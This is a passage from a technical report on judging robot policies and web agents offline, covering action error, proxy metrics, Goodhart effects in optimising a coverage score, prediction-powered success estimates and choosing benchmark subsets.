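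### Action error and the number of demonstrations

Lower action error should go with higher success, so Spearman's ρ would be close to −1 for a good proxy. The table counts Diffusion Policy twice because Cowling also trained it on demonstrations with the opening seconds, before the operator moved, cut out.

| Policy | Checkpoints | ρ, action error and success | ρ expected from the number of demonstrations alone (95% range) | ρ among checkpoints with the same demonstrations |
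|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 20 | −0.88 | −0.89 (−0.95 to −0.82) | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | 20 | −0.68 | −0.62 (−0.78 to −0.42) | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | 15 | −0.55 | −0.50 (−0.80 to −0.13) | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 10 | −0.48 | −0.48 (−0.76 to −0.16) | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | 10 | −0.23 | −0.34 (−0.70 to +0.29) | −0.16 |

Policies trained on more demonstrations have lower action errors and also succeed more often, which may explain why action error looks like a useful proxy in the third column, at least for ACT. To find out how much of the correlation this explains, Cowling simulated the trials 5,000 times, giving all checkpoints of one type trained on the same number of demonstrations the same chance of success, so that action error could contain no further information. Every observed correlation falls well within the simulated range.

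For every policy, the correlation between action error and the logarithm of the number of demonstrations is between −0.95 and −0.99. Action error therefore adds little information beyond the number of demonstrations, which a researcher already knows. In the coverage study, by contrast, most of the agreement remained after a partial correlation adjusted for page length.

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. Most combinations of policy and data had at most four training runs, and most runs had ten trials, so modest differences would be hard to detect. The ACT runs may not have differed in quality, since their results varied no more than expected by chance.

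The SmolVLA results are clearer because the training runs differed in how often the policy moved the arm. Four policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations moved it in two, three, six and ten of their ten trials, but their action errors differed by only about 1%.

### The wrong order across policy types

Action error was a poor way to choose between types of policy. With 200 demonstrations, the correlation (ρ) between action error and success across the five policies was +0.90, so policies with lower errors generally did worse. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error and succeeded in 3 of 110 trials across all training set sizes.

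| Policy, 200 demonstrations | Successful trials | Future steps in the error, H |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 35 of 40 | 100 |
| π0.5 | 29 of 40 | 50 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 12 of 30 | 24 |
| SmolVLA | 15 of 40 | 50 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | 2 of 20 | 24 |

Part of the inversion arises because Cowling averaged the error over 100 steps for ACT but only 24 for Diffusion Policy. Movements further in the future are harder to predict, so this raises ACT's error relative to Diffusion Policy's. Cowling plans to remove this problem by scoring all the policies over the same 24 steps.

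SmolVLA and π0.5 are the only two policy types that Cowling scored over the same number of steps. Their action errors were almost equal, 4.98 and 5.11, although π0.5 succeeded about twice as often, so the measure did not distinguish the good policy from the mediocre one. The overall correlation is also based on only five policies, and 5 of their 120 possible orders would give a ρ of at least +0.90.

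The experiment therefore doesn't establish that lower error generally means worse performance. But a developer who picked the policy with the lowest error would have ended up with a 10% success rate when another policy reached 87.5%.

### An arm that never moves

In the most common failure, the arm never left its starting position. This happened in 96% of trials with untrimmed Diffusion Policy and 47% with SmolVLA, but never with ACT or π0.5. The held-out demonstrations can't contain this failure because the demonstrator always moved eventually.

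In the recordings, the operator typically waited 2.8 seconds before moving, so the correct prediction in those frames is to hold still. A policy that has learned to hold still in the starting position gets a low error on them. The operator then moves, and the policy is scored on new images. On the real robot, the policy's own stillness means it receives nearly the same image again, so it continues to hold still.

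Cowling tested this explanation by cutting the idle frames from the training data. After this change, Diffusion Policy failed to start in 15 of 150 trials, compared with 106 of 110 before, and its successes rose from 3 of 110 to 49 of 150. A policy newly trained with the idle frames included still failed to start in nine of ten trials, so a change in the robot between sessions doesn't explain the improvement. Action error was slightly higher on the trimmed data, although the two sets of validation frames are not directly comparable.

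Idle frames can't be the whole cause, since ACT and π0.5 were trained on the same untrimmed demonstrations and always started. Lighting also mattered. The test room was darker than during recording, and in brighter light the Diffusion Policy trained on untrimmed demonstrations started in 16 of 50 trials instead of 2. The validation demonstrations came from the same sessions as the training data, so they couldn't reveal the effect of darker conditions either.

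SmolVLA's action error correlates only weakly with whether the arm starts (ρ = −0.18), but strongly with success in the trials where it does (ρ = −0.81). This makes sense because most of a demonstration consists of reaching, grasping and carrying, which the arm has to get right once it starts. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of the trials it started and π0.5 in 73%, in line with their nearly equal errors.

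Cowling doesn't compare the correlation of −0.81 with the correlation for the number of demonstrations alone. The success rate among started trials was 11%, 33%, 66%, 61% and 71% as the number of demonstrations rose from 12 to 200, so the number of demonstrations also ranks these five groups almost perfectly (ρ = 0.90). Action error measures something relevant once the arm is moving, but it may add no information beyond the number of demonstrations.

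Cowling proposes a direct test for failure to start that would also need no robot trials, but has not yet tried it. A researcher could show the policy the opening frames of the held-out demonstrations and check whether its predicted commands would move the arm within a second.

### Scoring only the critical moments

Ordinary action error counts every frame equally, although the exact path of an arm through empty space rarely matters. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calculates the error only during critical moments, such as grasping or inserting an object, which an AI agent finds in the videos. It also smooths the predictions as the robot's software would and allows for small timing differences.

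Across 27 policies in simulation, these changes moved ρ from −0.61 to −0.87 and reduced top-choice regret from 42.5 points to zero. Much of the gain came from restricting the error to critical moments, which by itself gave a ρ of −0.78 and a regret of 25.8 points.

Five of the policies differed only in the amount of training data. Ordinary error ranked these five almost backwards (ρ = +0.90), while the new measure had a ρ of −0.70. In Cowling's experiment, more data lowered the error for every policy type. So researchers can't assume that lower ordinary error means higher success, even within a single policy type.

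The evidence from real robots is mixed. Huang and colleagues made eight comparisons of only four policies each, covering four tasks with either new objects or new surroundings. The new measure ranked all four policies correctly in four comparisons, and ordinary error did so in one. For pulling out a plug in new surroundings, both measures had a ρ of +0.40. Results were weaker for the two tasks where different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations, because a policy could have a high error just for moving in a different style.

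Leaving out idle frames would keep the error from favouring a policy that holds still. But the error wouldn't show that such a policy never starts the task, because the arm is already partway through it at every critical moment.

### Testing 67 metrics at once

In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for an offline score other than action error that predicts success on real robots. They used 281 policies from seven families and about 1,700 real trials. A five-fingered robot hand had to unplug a network cable from one socket and plug it into another. For most policies, one model handled the grasp and another the insertion.

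The researchers ran the policies on held-out recordings and calculated 67 metrics, including validation loss, several kinds of prediction error, the smoothness of the predicted path, and statistics about how the model processes images. They correlated the metrics with success separately for different groups of policies. They counted a result as reliable only if it met three conditions.

The first condition deals with the number of tests. If 67 metrics had no relationship with success, a 5% significance threshold would still let about three through by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with

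0.05 × k / m

where m is the number of tests. It accepts every result up to the largest k whose p-value is below this limit. With 67 tests, accepting exactly five results requires the fifth-smallest p-value to be no more than 0.0037. On average, about 5% or fewer of the accepted results should then be false. Abbas and colleagues corrected over a grid of results for several groups of policies, so their actual limit was probably stricter.

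The correlation also had to keep the same sign after the researchers removed any single policy. This excludes results that depend on one unusual policy, but it is a mild requirement because a correlation can become much weaker without changing sign. Finally, each group had to include at least ten checkpoints.

Five metrics passed, all in one group of 21 connector-insertion checkpoints from a single policy family, iDP3. They are the predicted path's average speed, length, length relative to the demonstration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and spectral power, which reflects how much the path oscillates. Their correlations with success ranged from −0.70 to −0.80, so policies with shorter, smoother paths generally did better. Policies with jittery predictions tended to hover near the socket and miss it.

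The five metrics correlate with each other at between 0.82 and 0.99, so their results amount to one finding about smoothness. That finding is unlikely to be pure chance, since a correlation of −0.70 across 21 independent checkpoints would have a p-value of about 0.0004. But these checkpoints share an architecture and often training data, so they provide less evidence than 21 unrelated policies would. Smoothness alone can't be enough for success, because a policy that always predicted the same position would have the shortest and smoothest path possible.

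Validation loss had a correlation of +0.08 with success in the same group. No metric passed in the groups that mixed policies using ordinary images with policies using 3D point clouds. In those groups, some correlations changed sign depending on which policies the researchers included. No metric predicted how often the hand would pick up the connector. Abbas and colleagues suggest that grasps fail at the moment of first contact, which the recordings can't reproduce because they don't change with the policy's movements.

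### Learning to judge progress from past trials

A different approach, learned offline policy evaluation, trains a second model to judge how well a policy is doing. Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, train a model that estimates how many steps a robot still needs to complete its task. A liveness problem asks whether a system will ever reach a certain goal. The value V of a state s depends on the value of the next state, s′:

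V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ × min{l(s), V(s′)}

Here l(s) is −1 if the task is complete in state s and 1 if it isn't, and γ is a number slightly below 1. A state k steps before completion has value 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.993, the value is −0.986 one step before completion and about 0 at 99 steps, and it approaches 1 if the robot will never finish.

Trials that run out of time are a problem for this calculation, because the robot might have succeeded a few seconds later. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate values from successful trials first. Then, if a state in an unfinished trial looks like one from a successful trial, they give it a similar value and pass that value back to the states before it. For example, if time ran out just after a robot recovered from dropping a bowl, the robot would not be treated as having no chance of success.

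This method needs trials by the policy it evaluates, each labeled as a success or a timeout. Wang and colleagues used 200 training trials for each of two simulated tasks and 150 for folding cloth with a real robot, with equal numbers of successes and failures. In the cloth task, a person controlled the robot, so the model scored human performance.

They scored the method's predictions on individual frames from other trials, but didn't test whether it ranks policies correctly. For the last N steps of a successful trial, they counted how often the model predicted completion in fewer than N steps. For unfinished trials, they counted how often it predicted that the robot needed more steps than the task normally takes.

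| Task | Correct frames, successful trials | Correct frames, unfinished trials |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a bowl on a plate (simulated) | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| Placing a square nut on a peg (simulated) | 72.8% | 89.1% |
| Folding cloth (real robot) | 64.3% | 92.3% |

Without the second stage, the figures for folding cloth were 30.4% and 97.1%. The second stage makes the model much better at recognising when a run will succeed, but it also makes the model predict success slightly too often for runs that fail. The second stage helped least on the square nut task, where the policy couldn't recover after dropping the nut.

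This method is useful because it can show when a trial went wrong, for example when an object slipped from the gripper. It doesn't save effort in measuring a policy's success rate, because an evaluator who has run the policy 200 times already knows that rate with a standard error of at most 3.5 points. Wang and colleagues don't expect the method to be reliable on states unlike those in its training data, so a new policy that behaves differently would need new trials.

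### What applies to software agents

Without the comparison with the number of demonstrations, ACT's correlation of −0.88 would have looked like strong support for action error as a proxy. The same kind of comparison is useful for any proxy. For example, a developer who evaluates several versions of a web agent offline could check whether the score predicts success better than the amount of training data does.

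The poor results across policy types closely resemble a finding about web agents. Of the automatic web agents that Zheng and colleagues tested, FLAN-T5-XL matched the most recorded actions but completed the fewest live tasks. State mismatch can cause such reversals both on robots and on the web.

Software agents can get stuck much as the robot arm did. For example, an agent that responds to a loading page by waiting will keep waiting if the page never finishes loading. A person would eventually reload the page, so a recording contains at most a few such steps, and waiting may even count as correct on them. Letting each agent take its first few steps on some live tasks would take little time and catch many of these failures. The evaluator could also report separately how often an agent gets started and how often it then succeeds.

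Other results depend on how robots work. Cowling's robot recorded 30 frames per second, so a few seconds of hesitation added dozens of nearly identical training examples. Web recordings usually have one step per action, so they contain far fewer repeats. Smoothness has no obvious equivalent in an agent that chooses page elements. Neither does a small error in a joint angle, since the agent either clicks the right button or doesn't.

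Real trials are also easier to run in software than on robots. Evaluators can often reset a test website automatically and run many tasks at once, so they have less excuse for relying on an unchecked offline score.

The robot results are more relevant to step matching than to coverage, since step matching and action error both compare a policy's actions with recorded ones. Coverage is used to compare reduction methods, not policies, so we can infer little about it from a reversed ranking of policy types. The failure to start is more relevant to coverage, because failure sets also come only from successful runs.

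## Using a proxy to select and improve agents

A developer can use a proxy to cut a long list of candidates to a few and then run only those end to end. Mistakes in how the proxy ranks those few do no harm, because the real runs decide between them. Using the proxy as the target of a search is riskier. Enomoto and colleagues tried this with coverage and got a useful program, but with some loss of task success.

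### Screening 32 candidates

Suppose a developer has the 32 configurations from the coverage study and can run only five of them on WorkArena:

1. Set limits on page length and shortening time, and drop every candidate that exceeds them. Without limits, the full page always ranks first, and slow methods such as FocusAgent can take several places.
2. Score the remaining candidates on coverage and target-element recall.
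3. Pick five with high scores. The 59 instances can't reliably separate candidates less than about 10 points apart, so among close scores, choose methods that work differently.
4. Run the five on the same tasks with the intended policy model. Choose between them by success rate and time per step.
5. Keep the results, because each finalist adds a data point for checking the proxy later.

Each configuration took an average of 7.3 hours end to end. Adding the rough estimates for building the failure sets and shortening the pages gives the following totals.

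| Stage | Hours |
|---|---|
| Building the failure sets | 48 |
| Shortening the pages and scoring 32 candidates | 11 |
| Running five finalists | 36 |
| Total with screening | 95 |
| Running all 32 candidates | 232 |

If the failure sets already exist, screening takes 47 hours, a fifth of the time needed to run everything. The total also depends on which candidates reach the final stage, since one slow method such as FocusAgent can take as long as several fast ones.

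The 137 hours saved are best used for more runs of the finalists. That is enough time for almost four more rounds, which would more than halve the standard error of each success rate if the developer used new versions of the tasks. Repeating the same 33 tasks would help less, because much of the uncertainty comes from having so few tasks.

Coverage can't choose the policy model, but other proxies can screen models. Song and colleagues suggest using their short question sets to rank models and training checkpoints before full agent runs. Across four agent benchmarks, their predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average and ranked about 85% of pairs correctly. They warn that errors may be larger for models with an unfamiliar architecture or training method.

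A developer should recheck the correlation between proxy and success after any of three changes:

- A new policy model may use long pages differently. Some weaker models did better with less of the page, which coverage can't detect.
- A new website may depend on different information, as when BM25 did well on WebLINX and badly on WorkArena.
- A new type of method may do damage that the proxy doesn't measure, such as rewriting the text.

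Running eight configurations that differ in coverage would take about 58 hours at the average speed, or half that with fast methods. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* proposes a threshold for a related problem, in which a leaderboard tests agents on a subset of tasks. The leaderboard should occasionally run the full benchmark, and choose a new subset if Spearman's ρ between the two falls below 0.75. With only eight configurations, a proxy whose true correlation is 0.89 would have a measured correlation below 0.75 about one time in six by chance. So a low value is a reason to do more runs before abandoning the proxy.

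### Coverage as the target of a search

Enomoto and colleagues created their evolved programs with GEPA, a framework in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the best versions survive. They started from a short program that kept all buttons, links, menus and other interactive elements, along with any element that shared a word with the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash then proposed changes. Each version got a score on every training page:

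score = 1 if the shortened page is within the length limit and contains the whole failure set, and 0 otherwise

The search maximised the average of these scores. For WorkArena, it used 81 instances from separate runs, about half for training and half for validation, and took 70 calls to Gemini and 1.2 hours. For WebLINX, it used 249 instances and took 114 calls and 2.7 hours. Such a search is only practical with a fast proxy, since 70 end-to-end evaluations at 7.3 hours each would take three weeks.

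The researchers then ran the programs with the 20% length limit end to end, using Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

| | WorkArena, full page | WorkArena, evolved program | WebLINX, full page | WebLINX, evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction ratio | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Success rate | 48.5% | 40.9% | 14.4% | 12.7% |
| Time per step | 65.7 s | 30.2 s | 30.0 s | 9.7 s |

The WebLINX drop of 1.7 points is statistically significant (95% interval: 0.2 to 3.2). The WorkArena drop of 7.6 points is larger but not significant, because WorkArena has only 33 tasks, compared with 300 items in WebLINX. The WorkArena program could still be unsafe to use, since its interval includes losses of up to 22.7 points. A loss that large would mean the agent fails on almost half the tasks it could otherwise complete.

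Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure does. If both versions take the same number of steps per task, the evolved program cuts the agent's time per completed WorkArena task by about 46% (30.2/0.409 compared with 65.7/0.485). That is attractive if someone can retry failed tasks, but much less so if a failed task leaves a wrong record in a company's database.

The program was significantly better than other page-shortening methods in five of 12 comparisons across the two benchmarks, and significantly worse in none. On WebLINX, FocusAgent had almost the same success rate as the program at a similar page length but took about 190 seconds per step.

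Still, the experiment is a mild test of optimising for coverage, because the WorkArena training pages came from the same 33 task types as the final runs. The starting program is also not among the 32 configurations, so the end-to-end results don't show how much the improvement in coverage raised task success. Running the starting program and a few intermediate versions end to end would show this.

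The WorkArena program keeps 18 kinds of attribute and deletes the rest, including class. Deleting class caused the wrong click in the filter-incident-list task. It also lowers coverage by 10.2 points, or six pages, on the 59 evaluation instances, so this program can't score above about 90%. But class attributes take up a lot of space, and the search counts every page equally. Deleting them can therefore raise the score by bringing many pages within the length limit, however important the few pages it loses are.

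### Why optimisation can break a correlation

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government relies on them for control. His example was monetary policy, but Goodhart's law now covers any measure that becomes less reliable when people optimise for it. Optimising for coverage can make it less reliable in two different ways.

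One reason the winning program's score can be too high is luck. Suppose a search scores 70 programs whose true coverage has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the small number of training pages adds random errors of the same size. The winner will score about 13 points above the average program, but half of this lead will come from lucky errors, so it will shrink to less than 7 points on new pages.

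More training pages reduce that problem, but they don't help when the search finds programs whose coverage relates differently to task success. Ordinary reduction methods that keep a failure set usually also keep much else that the agent needs, but the score doesn't require this. The shortest WorkArena page with perfect coverage would contain only the failure set, fewer than two entries on average, and an agent could do almost nothing with it. A 20% length limit leaves room for much other content, which may be why the evolved program still worked. With a 1% limit, the highest-scoring programs would probably be much less useful.

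Medical researchers have the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements that stand in for outcomes such as survival. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and many prescribed drugs to suppress them. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, tested two of these drugs on patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. Extra beats did predict death, but the drugs also affected the heart in other ways.

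Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out what a surrogate must do to replace the true outcome. Besides predicting the outcome, it has to capture the treatment's whole effect on it:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Here T is the true outcome, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment. Once we know S, also knowing which treatment a patient received should not help us predict T any better. The heart drugs failed this test, because patients with suppressed beats were more likely to die if a drug had caused the suppression.

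For coverage, Z is the reduction method and T is the agent's success. Under the criterion, the agent should succeed equally often with any two methods that have the same coverage. Coverage can't meet this exactly, because a method can keep the failure set but delete the button the agent has to click. A developer can check how far off coverage is by fitting a line that predicts success from coverage across ordinary methods. If the evolved programs fall well below this line, the search has raised coverage in ways that don't help the agent.

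### Signs that a search has gone wrong

To notice such problems, a developer needs pages that the search never uses and an occasional end-to-end run of the current best program.

| Coverage on training pages | Coverage on new pages | Success in spot checks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises | flat | flat | The program fits the particular training pages |
| rises | rises | flat or falling | Coverage no longer reflects what the agent needs |
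| rises | rises | rises | The search is working |

In the first case, the developer should add instances. More instances of the same kind won't help in the second case, so the developer should look at pages where the agent fails even though the program keeps the failure set, find out what is missing, and add it to the score. An easy first step is to require the program to keep the target element as well.

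Small spot checks detect only large failures. The WorkArena comparison between the evolved program and the full page used two runs on each of 33 tasks, and its interval is 29 points wide. A check of that size would usually miss a 10-point loss. Between spot checks, the developer can show the policy model the shortened version of each new page and count how often the model chooses a correct action, which takes one call per page. Reading the program also helps, because a rule that names a particular element from a recorded page is unlikely to work on other pages.

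The new pages lose their value if the developer keeps checking them and changing the search in response. The developer can avoid this by holding back a final set of pages and checking it only once.

### Estimating a success rate from proxy scores and a few runs

Proxy scores can also make an estimate of one agent's success rate more precise, even if they are systematically too high or too low. The developer scores many tasks with the proxy, runs the agent live on a random sample of them, and uses the sample to correct the proxy. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robots, with a simulator as the proxy. In its simplest form,

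estimate = (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − Gᵢ) + (1/k) × Σ Gⱼ

Y is the live result for a task (1 for success, 0 for failure) and G is the proxy score. The first sum covers the n tasks with both, and the second covers k further tasks with only a proxy score. The first term corrects the second for the proxy's average error.

This version gives the proxy full weight, which can do more harm than good if the proxy is weak. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a more flexible version, called a control variate, that multiplies every G by a coefficient β. The best value and the resulting variance are

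β = k/(k + n) × Cov(Y, G)/Var(G)

variance = (1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × Var(Y)

where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the proxy score and the live result across tasks. Without a proxy, the variance would be Var(Y)/n.

In an invented example, a developer has recordings of 500 web tasks and uses offline task success (the agent matches every recorded action) as the proxy. The developer also runs the agent live on 100 of those tasks, chosen at random.

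| | Offline success | Offline failure |
|---|---|---|
| Live success | 26 | 20 |
| Live failure | 4 | 50 |

The live success rate on these tasks is 46% and the offline rate is 30%. The offline rate on the other 400 tasks is 34%, so the random sample was probably slightly harder than average. The simple formula gives 46 − 30 + 34 = 50%, with a standard error of 5.2 points. The standard error from the live runs alone is 5.0 points, so using the proxy this way makes the estimate slightly less precise.

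The best coefficient is 0.8 × 0.122/0.21 = 0.46. The estimate is then 46 + 0.46 × (34 − 30) = 47.9%, with a standard error of 4.4 points. Getting the same precision without the proxy would take about 130 live runs, so the offline scores save about 30 runs.

The gain depends heavily on ρ, which is 0.53 in the example. With the same numbers of tasks, 100 live runs would be worth 108 at a correlation of 0.3, 164 at 0.7 and 284 at 0.9. Badithela and colleagues needed 20–25% fewer real robot trials, but also describe a case where the simulator was too inaccurate to help. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of correction to combine real robot trials with simulated ones.

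Coverage's r of 0.944 across 32 configurations doesn't imply a high ρ, because ρ in this formula is the correlation across tasks for a single agent, which could be much lower. Coverage is also a poor fit because it is available only for tasks with a successful recorded run and a failure set, and these are not a random sample. Offline success is available for any recorded task, and outdated recordings make it less useful but don't bias the estimate.

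The developer must choose the live tasks at random. If they ran the 100 easiest tasks, the formula would wrongly apply the proxy's error on those tasks to the rest. Estimating β from the same live runs also introduces a small bias, which Luo and colleagues avoid when it matters by estimating β from separate data.

They also propose training a model to predict the live result from the proxy score and features of the task, which can raise ρ considerably. But live runs used for training can't also count towards the estimate. If the developer in the example used 30 of the 100 runs for training, ρ would have to rise from 0.53 to about 0.74 to make up for the lost runs. Results from earlier agents on similar tasks would provide training data without using up live runs.

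The same idea can correct methods that stop runs early, such as *EarlyEval*, which records a predicted result for each run it stops. If it predicts success too often, the success rate will be too high. A developer could estimate this error by letting a random share of the runs it would have stopped continue to the end, and then subtract it.

### Running fewer tasks

Instead of using a proxy, a developer can run the agent on only some of the benchmark's tasks. The best way to choose them depends on whether the goal is to estimate a success rate, rank agents or find failures.

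*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) uses published results to compare 15 ways of choosing tasks on ten agent benchmarks. Category partition groups tasks by features such as topic and length, then takes some from each group. The table shows the median error in the estimated success rate, in percentage points, when agents run 20% of the tasks. USACO is a set of competitive programming problems.

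| How the tasks are chosen | SWE-bench Verified | Online Mind2Web | USACO | Failures found, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 27.4 |
| Category partition | 1.8 | 1.7 | 13.8 | 29.0 |
| Closest to a 50% success rate among other agents | 12.6 | 13.6 | 12.3 | 39.8 |
| Hardest, as judged by a language model on several factors | 25.8 | 26.5 | 29.3 | 53.0 |

Choosing hard tasks finds almost twice as many failures as random sampling, which is useful for debugging, but it badly underestimates the success rate. Hard tasks also take longer. The 100 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks cost $80 to run, compared with $47 for the 100 chosen by category partition and $225 for all 500.

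Category partition did best overall and was significantly better than random sampling in a test across all the benchmarks. That test probably overstates the evidence, because the method picks one fixed set of tasks per benchmark, so a lucky or unlucky choice affects the results for every agent. An unlucky choice may explain the method's poor result on USACO. Random sampling is safer for a benchmark where nobody has checked the alternatives.

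Tasks of medium difficulty are much better for ranking agents than for estimating their success rates. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* found that rankings based only on tasks with past success rates of 30–70% correlated with the full Online Mind2Web ranking at an average ρ of 0.92. Random samples of the same size averaged 0.81, and the worst gave 0.54. Across benchmarks, rankings also remained reliable for agents built on an unfamiliar scaffold, while predictions of their actual scores became much less accurate.

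Even a proxy with a high correlation can misrank many pairs of similar systems. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how far apart two models' scores must be for a small set of questions to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With 10 questions, no selection method could do this for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. With 25, just over half of the comparisons between models of the same size were unlikely to come out right. Separating similar models often took 250 questions, and with that many, random sampling did about as well as the more elaborate methods.

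Agent benchmarks rarely have more tasks than they need to compare agents. If two agents differ by 5 points and get different results on 30% of tasks, it takes about 480 tasks for the difference to reach two standard errors. Online Mind2Web has only 300, so any subset of it is unlikely to separate them reliably.

Methods that learn which tasks to use also need complete results from other models. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) found that BestRand, a method close to random selection, had its largest advantage when only a few models had complete results and was still competitive when hundreds or thousands did. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* showed that learned methods can also fail on models stronger than those they learned from.

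Adding tasks doesn't always help either. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks and calculated how reliably each ranks agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, had reliabilities of at least 0.935. For the underlying models, they ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, because some models do better in one scaffold and others in another. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking would be

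σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(model × scaffold)/a)

where a is the number of scaffolds, σ²(model) is the variance between models, and σ²(model × scaffold) is the variance from models suiting different scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, two scaffolds limit reliability to 0.67 and four raise the limit to 0.80. In the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied, unlimited tasks would have added at most 0.097.

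The same reasoning applies to reduction methods, because they can suit some policy models better than others. A developer who wants a method that works with many policy models may learn more from testing a third model than from adding tasks. This isn't a concern for developers who will only use one model.

### Getting more information from each run

A success rate records only whether each run succeeded, so two agents tie on a task when both succeed or both fail. In *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, Diaz (2026) found such ties in 75% of comparisons across five groups of benchmarks. He proposes comparing how quickly the two agents made progress, which reduced ties to about 35%.

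Let g(R) be the number of steps an agent takes to reach a share R of the task's total progress, or infinity if it never does. Lexicographic return compares two runs at the highest level of progress where their times differ. Return-paired preference instead compares them at every level and weights each result by the size of the level:

preference = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × sign(g′(Rₖ) − g(Rₖ))

A positive result favours the run with times g, and a negative one favours the run with times g′.

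Suppose agent A completes half of a task in 4 steps and then gets stuck, while agent B completes half in 6 steps and the whole task in 12. Under return-paired preference, A gets +0.5 for completing the first half faster and −0.5 because only B finished the second half, so the two agents tie. Lexicographic return ranks B higher because only B completed the task.

With return-paired preference, Diaz found statistically significant differences in 78.4% of system pairs, compared with 58.5% using success alone. Diaz found none between runs of the same model, so the extra differences are unlikely to be noise. Much of the gain comes from partial credit rather than speed, since scoring only the final progress of each run already separates 73.4% of pairs. Partial credit requires a benchmark that records meaningful intermediate steps. If the benchmark records only success and the number of steps, speed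 is the only extra information.

Separating more pairs is useful only if the new ranking reflects what the developer wants. In one of Diaz's examples, agent A completes all five tasks, while agent B completes four slightly faster and fails the fifth. B wins four of the five comparisons, so his measures rank it first, but a company that needs every task done would choose A. The measures are better suited to comparing reduction methods, which are largely meant to save time, provided they use elapsed time instead of steps. Counting steps would ignore the minutes that a method like FocusAgent takes to shorten each page.
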